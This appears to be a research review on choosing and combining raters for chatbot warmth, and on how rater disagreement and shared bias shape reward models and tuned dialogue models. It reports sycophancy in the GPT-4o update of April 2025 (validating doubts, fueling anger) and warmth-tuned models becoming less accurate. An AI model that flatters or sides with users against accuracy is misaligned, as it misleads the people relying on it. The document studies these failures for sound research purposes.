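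Stricter scoring could explain why the experts agreed less with the recipients than the crowd did. Suppose the experts and the crowd were equally good at telling which responses the recipients liked, and all three groups' scores were equally spread out. If the crowd's average matched the recipients' average, the experts' average would have to be two standard deviations lower to reduce kappa from the crowd's 0.33 to the experts' 0.11. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the gap would be 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, which is large but possible if the experts were strict and the recipients polite.

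Correlations would help to show whether the experts are merely stricter, because they ignore differences in average score. If the experts' scores correlate with the recipients' as strongly as the crowd's do, strictness explains the result. If the crowd's scores correlate more strongly, lay raters are noticing something about recipients that the experts miss. Fifty conversations may be too few to tell, though, since a correlation of 0.33 in a sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.56.

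The recipients may also have been too polite to report what they really thought. Researchers could ask each recipient to choose the best of several responses, so that they couldn't rate them all equally highly. They could also promise that the writer would never see the scores, or interview recipients afterwards. If the interviews showed that recipients often gave a 6 when they were disappointed, the experts' low agreement with them would no longer be evidence that the experts judged poorly.

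### Patients and doctors watching the same consultation

Health researchers in England have carried out such interviews, following an earlier comparison of patients' ratings with those of trained raters. *Rating Communication in GP Consultations* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016) reports that comparison. The researchers filmed consultations with family doctors, and patients answered seven questions straight afterwards, including how good the doctor was at listening and at treating them with care and concern. From 529 patients, the researchers chose 28 whose answers were all "good" or "very good" and the 28 who gave the lowest scores. Four doctors experienced in teaching communication skills attended a two-hour training session on a rating scheme, then scored all 56 films.

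The average of the four doctors' scores had a reliability of 0.77, but its correlation with the patients' scores was only 0.29 (p = 0.054). Random error in the ratings weakens a correlation, and dividing by the square root of the reliability corrects for this:

0.29 / √0.77 = 0.33

Even if Burt and colleagues had hired enough raters to cancel out the raters' random errors, the correlation between raters' and patients' scores would probably have risen only to about 0.33. Error in the patients' scores may also have weakened it, but this couldn't be averaged out because each consultation has only one patient. But the researchers deliberately included many dissatisfied patients, which probably made the correlation higher than it would be in ordinary practice, where nearly everyone gives good scores.

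When patients and raters disagreed, the patients were usually more favourable. Of the 18 patients whose consultations the raters placed in their top third, 15 also gave a score of 75 or more out of 100, but so did 8 of the 19 whose consultations the raters placed in their bottom third. Burt and colleagues suggest that some patients may have been reluctant to criticise their doctor. They find this more plausible than the other explanation they consider, that patients had no way to mark out an excellent consultation because the scale stopped at "very good".

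Differences between the questions may also have contributed. The raters scored 12 aspects of the consultation, including how the doctor gathered and structured information. A patient can feel well cared for in a disorganised consultation. Patients also know how the doctor has treated them before, while an observer sees only one visit.

The interviews offer some support for the idea of reluctance. In *Investigating the meaning of ‘good’ or ‘very good’ patient evaluations of care* (Burt, Newbould and colleagues, 2017), 50 patients watched the film of their own consultation up to four weeks later and talked through each of their questionnaire answers. Two doctors who hadn't seen the questionnaires classed the comments as positive, neutral or negative.

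| Answer on the questionnaire | Positive comments | Neutral comments | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 84.6% | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Good | 41.9% | 39.2% | 18.9% |

No patient had ticked "poor" or "very poor" for anything, yet one who had given a favourable answer said of the doctor in the interview, "She wasn't very caring and she wasn't concerned about it at all." Some patients may have changed their minds after watching the film or as the weeks passed, so a critical comment doesn't prove that the original answer was insincere. Most patients who ticked "very good" seem to have meant it, but "good" was ambiguous and often stood for something closer to "all right". Anyone collecting warmth ratings from chatbot users could check for the same pattern by interviewing a few people who chose the second-highest score.

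Burt and colleagues suggest that patients' scores are more trustworthy for comparing doctors than as absolute grades. In a simulation for the 2016 study, the average of 30 patients' scores per doctor correlated at 0.97 with the trained raters' scores. But the simulation made patients' scores depend on the raters' scores and otherwise vary at random, so it left out any preference that real patients share and trained raters don't.

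### Empathy ratings and the results of therapy

Clients and trained raters can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be judging different things. Psychotherapy researchers separate *received* empathy, which the client rates, from *expressed* empathy, which an observer rates, and have tested which better predicts whether clients improve.

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, combined results from 59 groups of clients, 3,599 people in all. The overall correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.31, so empathy accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes. An update, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, covered 6,138 clients and put the correlation at 0.28. That is far above the 0.02 for counts of reflections. The 2011 review gives separate figures for each kind of rater:

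| Source of the empathy score | Average correlation with outcome | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist | 0.20 | 11 |
| Accuracy of the therapist's guesses about the client | 0.08 | 5 |

Clients' ratings of empathy correlated most strongly with outcome, but the difference between clients and observers was not statistically significant. Clients had the advantage of having attended the therapy, while observers using some of the early scales heard only two to five minutes of a recording. Clients also often rate the outcome themselves. Someone who is generally pleased with therapy may report both an understanding therapist and a good result, which would raise the correlation. Elliott and colleagues found slightly stronger correlations when the outcome was a broad measure such as satisfaction, which overlaps with empathy. Clients who get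 better for other reasons may also come to see their therapist as more understanding.

Observers' and clients' ratings of empathy correlate only moderately, so each probably contains some information that the other lacks. If they correlated at about 0.3, as in the English consultations, the best combination of the two would correlate with outcome at about 0.36, compared with 0.32 for clients' ratings alone. That is a small gain for the cost of training observers, but a service that already has both sets of ratings could use them together.

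The low figure for accuracy is surprising, but the studies behind it tested therapists' general knowledge of their clients. Therapists guessed how clients would describe themselves on questionnaires about personality or symptoms, and those who guessed well had hardly better outcomes than those who guessed poorly. A better test of attunement would be to play back a session and compare the therapist's account of each moment with the client's. Elliott and colleagues knew of no study that had linked accuracy measured this way to outcomes.

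Professionals don't seem to be good judges of how empathetic their patients find them. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients gave their oncologists an average of 85 for empathy and the oncologists gave themselves 62. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Patients' anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being were associated with their own ratings but not with the oncologists' ratings. As in therapy, though, patients who felt better may have rated everything more favourably.

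Research on the therapeutic alliance, the working partnership between client and therapist, shows a similar gap. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel) found that clients' and therapists' ratings correlated at 0.36 and that clients rated the alliance 0.63 standard deviations higher. Yet Flückiger (2018), drawing on more than 300 studies, reports that a better alliance is associated with better outcomes whoever rates it. A rater's scores can therefore help predict outcomes even if they don't agree closely with the client's.

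### Lay people in the patient's place

Researchers often can't reach the person addressed, for instance when they have only an old transcript. Some then use lay raters in that person's place. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* used two, and supports that choice by citing research in which clinicians missed 70% to 90% of the openings patients gave them for an empathic response, and other research in which clinicians' and patients' ratings of empathy diverged.

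The two raters read patients' questions to doctors and decided whether each called for an emotional reaction, such as an expression of concern, and whether it called for an acknowledgement of what the patient was going through. After training, they separately judged 1,296 questions. They disagreed about emotional reactions on 24% of the questions (kappa 0.52) and about acknowledgement on 31% (kappa 0.40). If each patient either did or didn't want such a response, one of the raters was wrong about what the patient wanted each time they disagreed.

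Nobody asked the patients for their own ratings, so the study can't show whether the raters were good substitutes for them, or better ones than clinicians. The raters were a computer science graduate and a linguistics graduate in Pakistan. They weren't doctors, but they may have had little else in common with a particular patient. A larger and more varied group would make better substitutes, especially if researchers checked its ratings against those of some real patients.

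Medical researchers use the term *analogue patients* for people who watch a recorded or acted consultation and answer as if they were the patient. In one experiment described in *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research*, 80 lay people who were waiting to see a doctor each watched one of five films. In two films, the doctor showed no uncertainty. In the other three, the doctor expressed uncertainty and then either ignored it or looked something up. The questions used the word "I" to help viewers put themselves in the patient's position. A question such as "Would I feel understood?" could help a rater of replies to Mara in the same way.

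### When recipients like the wrong thing

The viewers in that experiment were less satisfied when the doctor expressed more uncertainty. Some of those doctors may have been honest about their doubts, and a doctor who wanted high ratings would learn to hide them. Recipients know how a reply made them feel but may not know whether it was true or good for them. Mara could feel understood by the reply that sides with her and then not speak to her sister for months.

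The best argument for asking experts is that a counsellor may recognise when a reply takes sides in a quarrel, which the crowd raters in Chi and colleagues' study often failed to report, and may know how such quarrels tend to develop. The argument depends on experts using that knowledge when they rate. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists compared therapists' answers to real questions with answers from language models, without being told that models had written any of them. Both groups found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive.

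Wang and colleagues don't know how these ratings would relate to clinical results, so the therapists may have been right to prefer the models' answers. But the therapists' ratings provide no evidence that professionals will correct for lay people's preferences. If a polished answer has a hidden fault, both groups may miss it when asked a general question about support.

Recipients' ratings can also conflict with their own choices. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe experiments in which people rated empathic replies from AI more highly than replies from humans and felt more heard by the AI, but still tended to choose a human when they could pick who would respond. Similarly, 74% of the participants in Wang and colleagues' study would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support. People may rate a reply on its wording but choose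 a responder for the relationship, in which case neither answer is mistaken, and a high warmth score is poor evidence that someone wants a chatbot's company.

### Choosing a rater for the purpose

Much of the argument about whether lay people or experts are the better raters comes from treating three different aims as one.

| Aim of the rating | Example question about a reply to Mara | Who can best answer |
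|---|---|---|
| Felt experience | Did it make her feel understood? | Mara |
| Observable behaviour | Does it agree that her sister is selfish? | Trained observers |
| Later outcome | How were she and her sister getting on a month later? | Nobody who only reads the conversation |

The recipient is the natural person to ask how a conversation felt, as long as researchers check whether politeness affects the answers. If the recipient can't be asked, several lay people in a similar situation are probably the next best choice. Experts could also substitute if their predictions matched recipients' reports, but in Kumar and colleagues' data they mostly didn't.

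Raters of observable behaviour need a shared standard, which training can give them. Trained observers can look for a named feeling or an attack on someone who isn't there, whether or not the recipient noticed it. Their agreement is good evidence that they are applying the definitions consistently, but not that the behaviour matters to recipients, as the research on reflections shows. Researchers have to test that separately.

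In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, a study of calls to a mental health helpline, callers were less distressed at the end when the counsellor had higher empathy ratings. The correlation was −0.41 on one rating scale, −0.44 on another and a statistically non-significant −0.23 on a third. Empathy ratings were unrelated to distress at the start of the call, so the counsellors with high ratings hadn't just taken calmer callers. Callers who feel better at the end of a call may not still feel better the next day, and researchers would have to follow them up to find out.

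Once researchers have outcome data, they can find out which raters' scores predict outcomes and use those raters where follow-up is impractical. Without such data, choosing a psychiatrist to predict outcomes assumes that clinical knowledge makes the predictions accurate. Clinicians' poor record of predicting suicide is a reason to test that assumption first.

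## What rater disagreement does to a tuned dialogue model

Developers who tune a chatbot mostly rely on raters' choices between replies, and tuning pushes the model towards the kinds of replies the raters prefer. The developers rarely know how Mara felt or how she and her sister were getting on a month later. The effect of disagreement depends on its cause. Careless mistakes mostly weaken what the model learns, whereas a bias that all the raters share can teach it to favour the wrong replies with great confidence.

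### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set it out for language models. Each reply has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

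At a gap of 0, raters choose each reply half the time. At a gap of 1, 73% choose A, and at a gap of 2, 88% do. Conversely, if a share p of raters choose A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

Developers train the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If one pair of replies had many labels, the learned gap between their scores would settle at the value that corresponds to the share of raters who chose each reply. Real datasets have only a few labels per pair, so the reward model also has to generalise from similar pairs.

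### Random error

Suppose that careful raters would prefer a warm reply to a cool one 80% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1.39. If fatigue or skimming flips a quarter of the labels at random, the share recorded for the warm reply is

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

The learned gap is then ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, less than half its correct size. The warm reply still scores higher, as it would with any error rate below one half. Collecting more labels of the same quality would give a more precise estimate of the 65% but wouldn't bring it back to 80%.

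The smaller gap matters when warmth competes with something raters judge more reliably. If raters also prefer replies with practical advice 80% of the time, but flip only 5% of those labels, the learned gap for advice is 1.21. The reward model would then give advice about twice the weight of warmth, although careful raters care about both equally.

### Raters with opposite standards

Now suppose that 60% of raters consider loyalty part of warmth and choose the reply that sides with Mara nine times in ten. The other 40% dislike the attack on her sister and choose the other reply just as often. The siding reply's overall share is

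0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58

Every rater has a strong preference, with a gap of 2.20 in one direction or the other. But the learned gap is only 0.32, which would fit people who hardly care which reply they get. With one label from each rater, the developer can't tell this group from one where everyone is nearly indifferent.

Majority voting hides the division further. With five randomly chosen raters per pair, the siding reply wins the vote 65% of the time, and with 101 it wins about 95%. A developer who pays for more raters but records only the winner gets a dataset in which the siding reply looks clearly better.

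Tuning can also turn a small reward gap between two replies into a large change in behaviour. Im and Li (2025) give the relevant formula in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* for direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model. A reply's implied reward is β × ln(probability after tuning / probability before tuning), where the developer sets β. If β is 0.1 and the untuned model would give each reply equally often, a gap of 0.32 makes the reply that takes Mara's side about 25 times as likely as the other. The tuned model would take her side 96% of the time, although 40% of raters object to that reply. Developers usually stop training before the model fits its data this closely, so the real shift would probably be smaller.

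### A bias that raters share

Suppose raters who noticed the attack on Mara's sister would choose the siding reply 40% of the time. Most raters don't notice it, and 70% of all raters choose that reply. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the recorded share runs from about 61% to 79%. With 10,000 labels, it runs from about 69% to 71%, so the developer becomes more certain of a figure that is 30 percentage points too high.

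The reward gap should be −0.41 but comes out at 0.85, so the shared mistake adds 1.25 to the reward for the reply that takes the user's side. If raters make the same mistake with other conversations, the reward model can learn to give a bonus for taking the user's side, even in conversations no rater has seen. The crowd raters who missed two in five cases of endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study may have had this kind of bias.

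### Leniency in scores and in comparisons

Leniency cancels in one rater's choices but not in scores, so it matters to developers who train reward models on scores for single replies.

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrist C scored replies an average of 1.69 points lower than psychiatrist A on boundaries. All three psychiatrists scored every reply, so C's strictness didn't favour some replies over others. But if C had scored only replies about self-harm and A only those about ADHD, a reward model trained on their scores would have learned to score replies about self-harm lower. Assigning replies to raters at random would turn this bias into noise.

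Jafari and colleagues object that averaged ratings are "arithmetic compromises" that erase each expert's philosophy. This is fair for raters with opposite standards, like those who disagree about Mara's sister. It applies less well to raters who differ in leniency, because pairwise comparisons would remove that difference. But comparisons can't recover distinctions that a rater never made. Rater C gave 92% of replies the same score for boundaries, so at least 85% of randomly chosen pairs would be ties.

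Just as some raters score more leniently than others, some state stronger preferences when asked *how much* better one reply is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used such a scale to collect more than 40,000 comparisons through two companies. Raters from one company mostly called a reply "better", while raters from the other more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to judge more strongly, though the prompts also differed. According to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, one training method gives the strongest judgements three times the weight of the mildest, so a rater who habitually exaggerates has more influence on the model than a cautious one.

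### Experiments with wrong labels

To test the effect of random error, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy at picking the reply that raters preferred. The researchers conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

That seems too optimistic, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing. Their other finding fits the arithmetic above. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, so the reward gaps shrank well before the order of most replies changed.

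Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people said which of two replies was better and by how much. To compare two kinds of error, they moved some ratings one step up or down the scale in one set of tests and replaced ratings with random ones in the other. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models on which guessing scores about 0.50.

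| Share of labels changed | Moved one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Replacing labels with random ones did less damage than you might expect from the share replaced, partly because many random labels are right by luck. On this seven-point scale, replacing half the labels reverses only about a fifth of the preferences. On a second test, RM-Bench, replacing a quarter of the labels made almost no difference (0.655 against 0.654).

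The one-step changes were equally likely to move a label up or down, so they largely cancelled out. A single step also can't reverse a preference, because the scale has a tie in the middle. Afsharrad and colleagues call these changes systematic and conclude that their method is robust to raters who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference. But the experiment doesn't test the effect of a rater who pushes labels in one direction, as someone who favours replies that take the user's side would.

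Shen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it either, and their accuracy measure could hide it. They checked each reward model partly against labels held back from the same dataset. If the raters shared a bias, those labels would contain it too, and a model that had learned the bias would score well on them.

The effect of random error also depends on how different the two replies are. Im and Li proved, under simplifying assumptions about how a model represents text, that tuning can tolerate error rates approaching one half given enough clearly separated preferred and rejected examples. When the examples are harder to tell apart, the model needs far more data. Two kind replies from well-tuned chatbots are probably hard to tell apart, so errors in rating warmth may do more harm than errors in rating whether a reply answers the question.

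Experiments on real preference data show a similar effect. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned more from clear preferences than from ambiguous ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the fifth of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it. Reversing random labels would have had no effect, so most of these labels must have been wrong by the standard of the test data.

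A reward model's accuracy may also understate the harm to the chatbot. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) simulated errors in training data for summaries and dialogue, and found that the quality of the tuned models could be highly sensitive to the error rate. A likely reason is that accuracy only measures whether the better reply gets the higher reward, while tuning also depends on the size of the difference between the rewards. Tuning steers the model towards the replies with the highest predicted rewards, some of which score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that tuning amplifies the reward model's errors.

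### Agreement in preference datasets

Early projects reported modest agreement. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement among the raters behind InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that helped establish this kind of tuning. That is a kappa of about 0.46 if each reply in a pair was equally likely to win. Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a large set of comparisons, in the same year. Wang and colleagues attribute its quality problems partly to crowd workers with limited quality control, and Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of its labels are wrong.

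Pan and colleagues estimate the figure at 39% for HH-RLHF, 48% for a dataset based on Reddit and only 4% for HelpSteer, whose raters had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments. Training may not explain HelpSteer's lower figure, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, replies and scales. The estimates come from software that flags labels that don't fit a model's predictions. The software can't distinguish a careless label from a considered minority opinion, so 39% is better understood as the share of labels that are hard to predict.

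More recent datasets report much higher agreement, but the figures depend heavily on which ratings the researchers kept:

| Dataset | Ratings included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Preferences, with divided pairs kept | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Preferences, with divided pairs kept | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores as first collected | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores after quality checks | 0.706 |
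| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three closest ratings for each pair | 0.890 |

The first two figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which recovered individual ratings that the published datasets had merged. The next two come from *HelpSteer2* (2024), whose quality checks included removing raters who often disagreed with others. Like a pass mark in rater training, this raises agreement even if the people removed weren't careless.

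The selection in HelpSteer3-Preference was even stricter. Three to five people compared each pair of replies, choosing one of six answers that ranged from the first being much better to the second being much better. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart.

Suppose five people chose their answers by rolling a die. At least three would favour the same reply, and those three answers would be at most two points apart, so the rule would never drop a pair. The three closest ratings would have a weighted kappa of nearly 0.9. With only three people rolling dice, the rule would drop about 72% of pairs, but the remaining pairs would still have a kappa of about 0.83.

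Reward models trained on the real raters' choices scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which they couldn't have done if the raters had been guessing. But the published kappa of 0.890 is almost no evidence of how well the raters agreed before the selection.

None of these datasets measures agreement on warmth. Most of the prompts are general requests, often about science or programming, and raters judged overall quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons that raters wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. The researchers attribute these low figures to their instructions, which told raters to focus on substance. However, a rater who likes a reply because it agrees with the user may not realise it, and few requests for code contain an opinion that a reply could agree or disagree with.

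### Confident rewards for divided raters

Zhang and colleagues found that in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred different replies and at least one felt strongly about it. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand and found that differences in taste or unclear requests influenced more than 75% of them. Raters most often disagreed about how long and detailed a reply should be. Mistakes in the replies, which some raters may have missed, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

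They then checked how reward models scored pairs of replies on which raters had disagreed. A model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores rated its favoured reply an average of 1.57 points higher than the other when raters had agreed. The gap was still 1.22 points when they were divided, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one reply and some the other. Models based on the Bradley–Terry formula had the same problem of favouring one reply when raters were divided, even when the researchers trained them on every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

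Opposite standards produced a small gap in the worked example, but Zhang and colleagues' models produced large ones, probably because they had to generalise. If longer replies usually win, a reward model may score the longer reply much higher even when the raters disagree about length. A chatbot tuned on such rewards would learn one group's taste as if everybody shared it. The same could happen with replies that take the user's side, though Zhang and colleagues didn't study those.

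### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattery.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably made the shift worse.

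Before OpenAI released the update, the company's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and none of the planned pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the users' favourable results and the testers' vague unease. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

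In the terms used here, the users were recipients and the testers were professional experts, though the testers were experienced designers of models, not clinicians or trained observers of conversation. They knew OpenAI's written standards for how a model should behave, which discourage sycophancy, and that may have helped them more than any skill at judging warmth.

The case is good evidence that different raters can lead to different decisions about a release, since OpenAI might have held the update back if it had given the testers' impressions more weight. The case is weaker evidence that testers are better judges in general, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of them had doubts, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well.

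It is even harder to tell how much the choice of raters affected the training, because OpenAI introduced the thumbs-up reward together with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the effect of users' ratings, the company would have to train the same model with and without them.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put some emphasis on variety among users, writing that "a single default can't capture every preference". That describes users with opposite standards. The later account describes something closer to a shared bias, because the users in the trial mostly liked the update. Adding more users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked it, without showing whether the replies were good for them.

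### Warmth training without raters

The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that training for warmth can reduce accuracy even when no rater has made a mistake. GPT-4o wrote the 3,667 warmer replies that the researchers used for training, with instructions to keep the content the same. The five warm models then made more errors than the originals on questions with known answers:

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
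|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The increase averaged 7.4 points overall, 11.9 when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the overall average.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better, so retraining itself doesn't explain the errors. The warm models also roughly matched the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge. They apparently kept most of their ability but used it less reliably in conversation.

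The warmth in this experiment came from rewritten examples, not from anyone's preferences, so the result isn't evidence about the choice of raters. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters who reward warmth over correctness may teach models to put harmony before honesty, but only as one possible reason why warmth and correctness conflict. The result is still a warning that a model tuned on warmth ratings might become less accurate, even if the raters agree perfectly on which reply is warmer.

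### Changing the raters

A direct way to test how rater disagreement affects a model is to tune copies of it on ratings from different people and compare the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) did this with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in different social groups. It also varied the rating scale, the way of combining conflicting ratings, and the tuning method.

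The rating scale and the way disagreements were handled had stronger effects than the raters' social group. Keeping the raters' disagreements in the training data reduced toxic output 53% more than using the majority's choice, and a five-point scale worked 22% better than a yes/no question. So a developer who replaces crowd workers with another group but still trains on the majority's choice may be changing the less important part of the process.

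The study compared social groups, not levels of training or expertise, and toxicity is easier to recognise than poor attunement. A similar experiment for warmth would have crowd raters, trained observers and clinicians choose between the same pairs of replies, then tune a separate copy of a model on each group's choices. Users who didn't know which copy they were talking to could then rate the conversations, while trained observers checked how often each copy took the user's side.

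## Ways to collect and combine ratings of subtle qualities

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers have to choose raters and methods on weaker evidence. They also need to consider what the ratings are for, because a method that makes observers' ratings more consistent can make them match recipients' feelings less closely.

### Questions about behaviour

A project can replace the question of how warm a reply is with several questions that raters can answer by pointing to its words. For a reply to Mara, they might check whether it names a feeling, whether it calls that feeling understandable, whether it claims to know why her sister forgot, and whether it blames her sister. The reply that sides with Mara gets four yeses and the other gets two.

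Chi and colleagues asked raters first whether a behaviour was present and then how strong it was. They give three reasons for including the yes/no question. The share of replies that contain a behaviour is easier to interpret than an average strength. The yes/no answers also show whether raters missed a behaviour or noticed it and judged it weaker, which is how the researchers found that the crowd often missed endorsement. Finally, weighted kappa becomes unstable when a behaviour is rare. But kappa for a yes/no question also drops when one answer is rare, as it did for the invented raters who agreed on 74 replies out of 100.

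Splitting a quality into parts seems to help raters agree only when the parts leave visible signs. Kumar and colleagues criticise one rating scheme for treating empathy as a single quality, and partly blame this for its low reliability. Yet the three experts reached a median kappa of 0.53 on that scheme's one question about empathy, and the scheme's low average is due more to its question about fluency. The experts agreed less on narrower questions in another scheme, about validating emotions (0.39) and showing understanding through paraphrase (0.43). This comparison is rough because the conversations and scales differed.

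Splitting a quality into separate questions can also produce several versions of the same question. In the scheme that asks whether someone would feel understood, accepted, seen and so on, the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions were more than 90% predictable from their other answers. Raters spend time on the later questions even though those add very little information.

Raters may also say "no" to avoid a follow-up question about strength, so it would be sensible to ask all the yes/no questions before any follow-ups. Any list of behaviours will leave something out, so keeping one general question about warmth would help a team find replies, such as form letters, that score high on the list but still read as cold.

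### Training and testing raters

Even clear questions need raters who interpret them the same way. The project behind PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, taught raters a shared interpretation without the months of practice that some observers of therapy or parenting get (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, *PLLuM*, 2025). About 40% of the raters were researchers and specialists from the project, and the rest were outside contractors. The project received 70 outside applications, and applicants had to rate replies, correct flawed ones, write better answers and justify any low scores they gave.

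All the raters then scored and ranked 100 examples for which experts had already set the answers. They received individual reports on their errors and met in groups to discuss difficult cases. Only those who agreed closely enough with the experts could start the real work. Senior raters then checked samples from each batch, looking for extreme scores, criteria applied inconsistently and signs of fatigue.

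This is a practical model for a chatbot project, but it is weak evidence of what training achieves. Kocoń and colleagues describe the pass mark only as "project thresholds". Raters who fell short of it left, so any agreement among the rest could come from selection as well as practice. A project could separate these effects by giving every trainee one set of examples before the feedback and a different set afterwards, then comparing all the trainees' scores, including those of the trainees who failed.

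The PLLuM raters mostly judged matters such as correctness, safety and the quality of the Polish. Experts can defend an answer about a fact more easily than one about warmth. If an applicant fails a test on warmth, it shows that the applicant reads replies differently from the project's experts, and those experts may read them differently from Mara.

The project's way of turning scores into preferences has a flaw that training can't remove. For some prompts, different raters scored the two replies, and the one with the higher average was marked as preferred, so a reply could win because it went to the more lenient rater. Only 2,307 of the 57,374 preference pairs came from scores. Nearly all the others came from one rater ranking four replies, which cancels out leniency. But four ranked replies produce six pairs, and each reply appears in three of them, so misjudging one reply can affect up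 to three pairs.

### Adding raters

A developer can also accept that individual raters are unreliable and hire more of them. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula around gives the number needed for a chosen reliability. For an average with a reliability of 0.80, it is

number of raters = 4 × (1 − r) / r

where r is the reliability of one rater. The examples in the table are from Chi and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues.

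| Reliability of one rater | Example | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Crowd raters on endorsement | 46 |
| 0.20 | Psychiatrists on empathy | 16 |
| 0.30 | Crowd raters on soothing (0.29) | 10 |
| 0.60 | Trained observers on counsellors' empathy | 3 |

These numbers are only as accurate as the estimates of r. The confidence interval for soothing ran from 0.15 to 0.44, so the project might need as many as 23 raters or as few as six. For endorsement, it would need 18 raters at the upper end of the interval, and no number would be enough at the lower end. A pilot study should therefore be large enough to estimate r reasonably well before anyone sets a budget.

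Training costs money at the start, while extra raters cost money for every reply. Suppose each rating takes three minutes and training raises r from 0.30 to 0.60. The project then needs three ratings per reply instead of ten, which saves 21 minutes. If ten raters each train for five hours, the project recovers those 50 hours after about 143 replies. If trained raters also earn twice as much per hour, recovering the cost takes 500 replies. With a smaller gain, from 0.30 to 0.40, and no rise in pay, it takes 250. Large projects can recover the cost of training fairly easily, but a study of 100 replies probably can't.

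This calculation treats all disagreement as random error, so it doesn't account for mistakes that most raters share, such as overlooking endorsement. A shared mistake could also explain why averaging crowd scores didn't close the gap with experts in Kumar and colleagues' study. But the study's chats about work typically had only three crowd raters each, which may have been too few.

### Correcting for leniency

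Some of the disagreement is leniency, which a project can estimate and remove. The usual tool in educational testing is the many-facet Rasch model. It assumes that four things decide whether a rater gives a reply a score of k or the score just below it:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = warmth of the reply − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the question − height of step k

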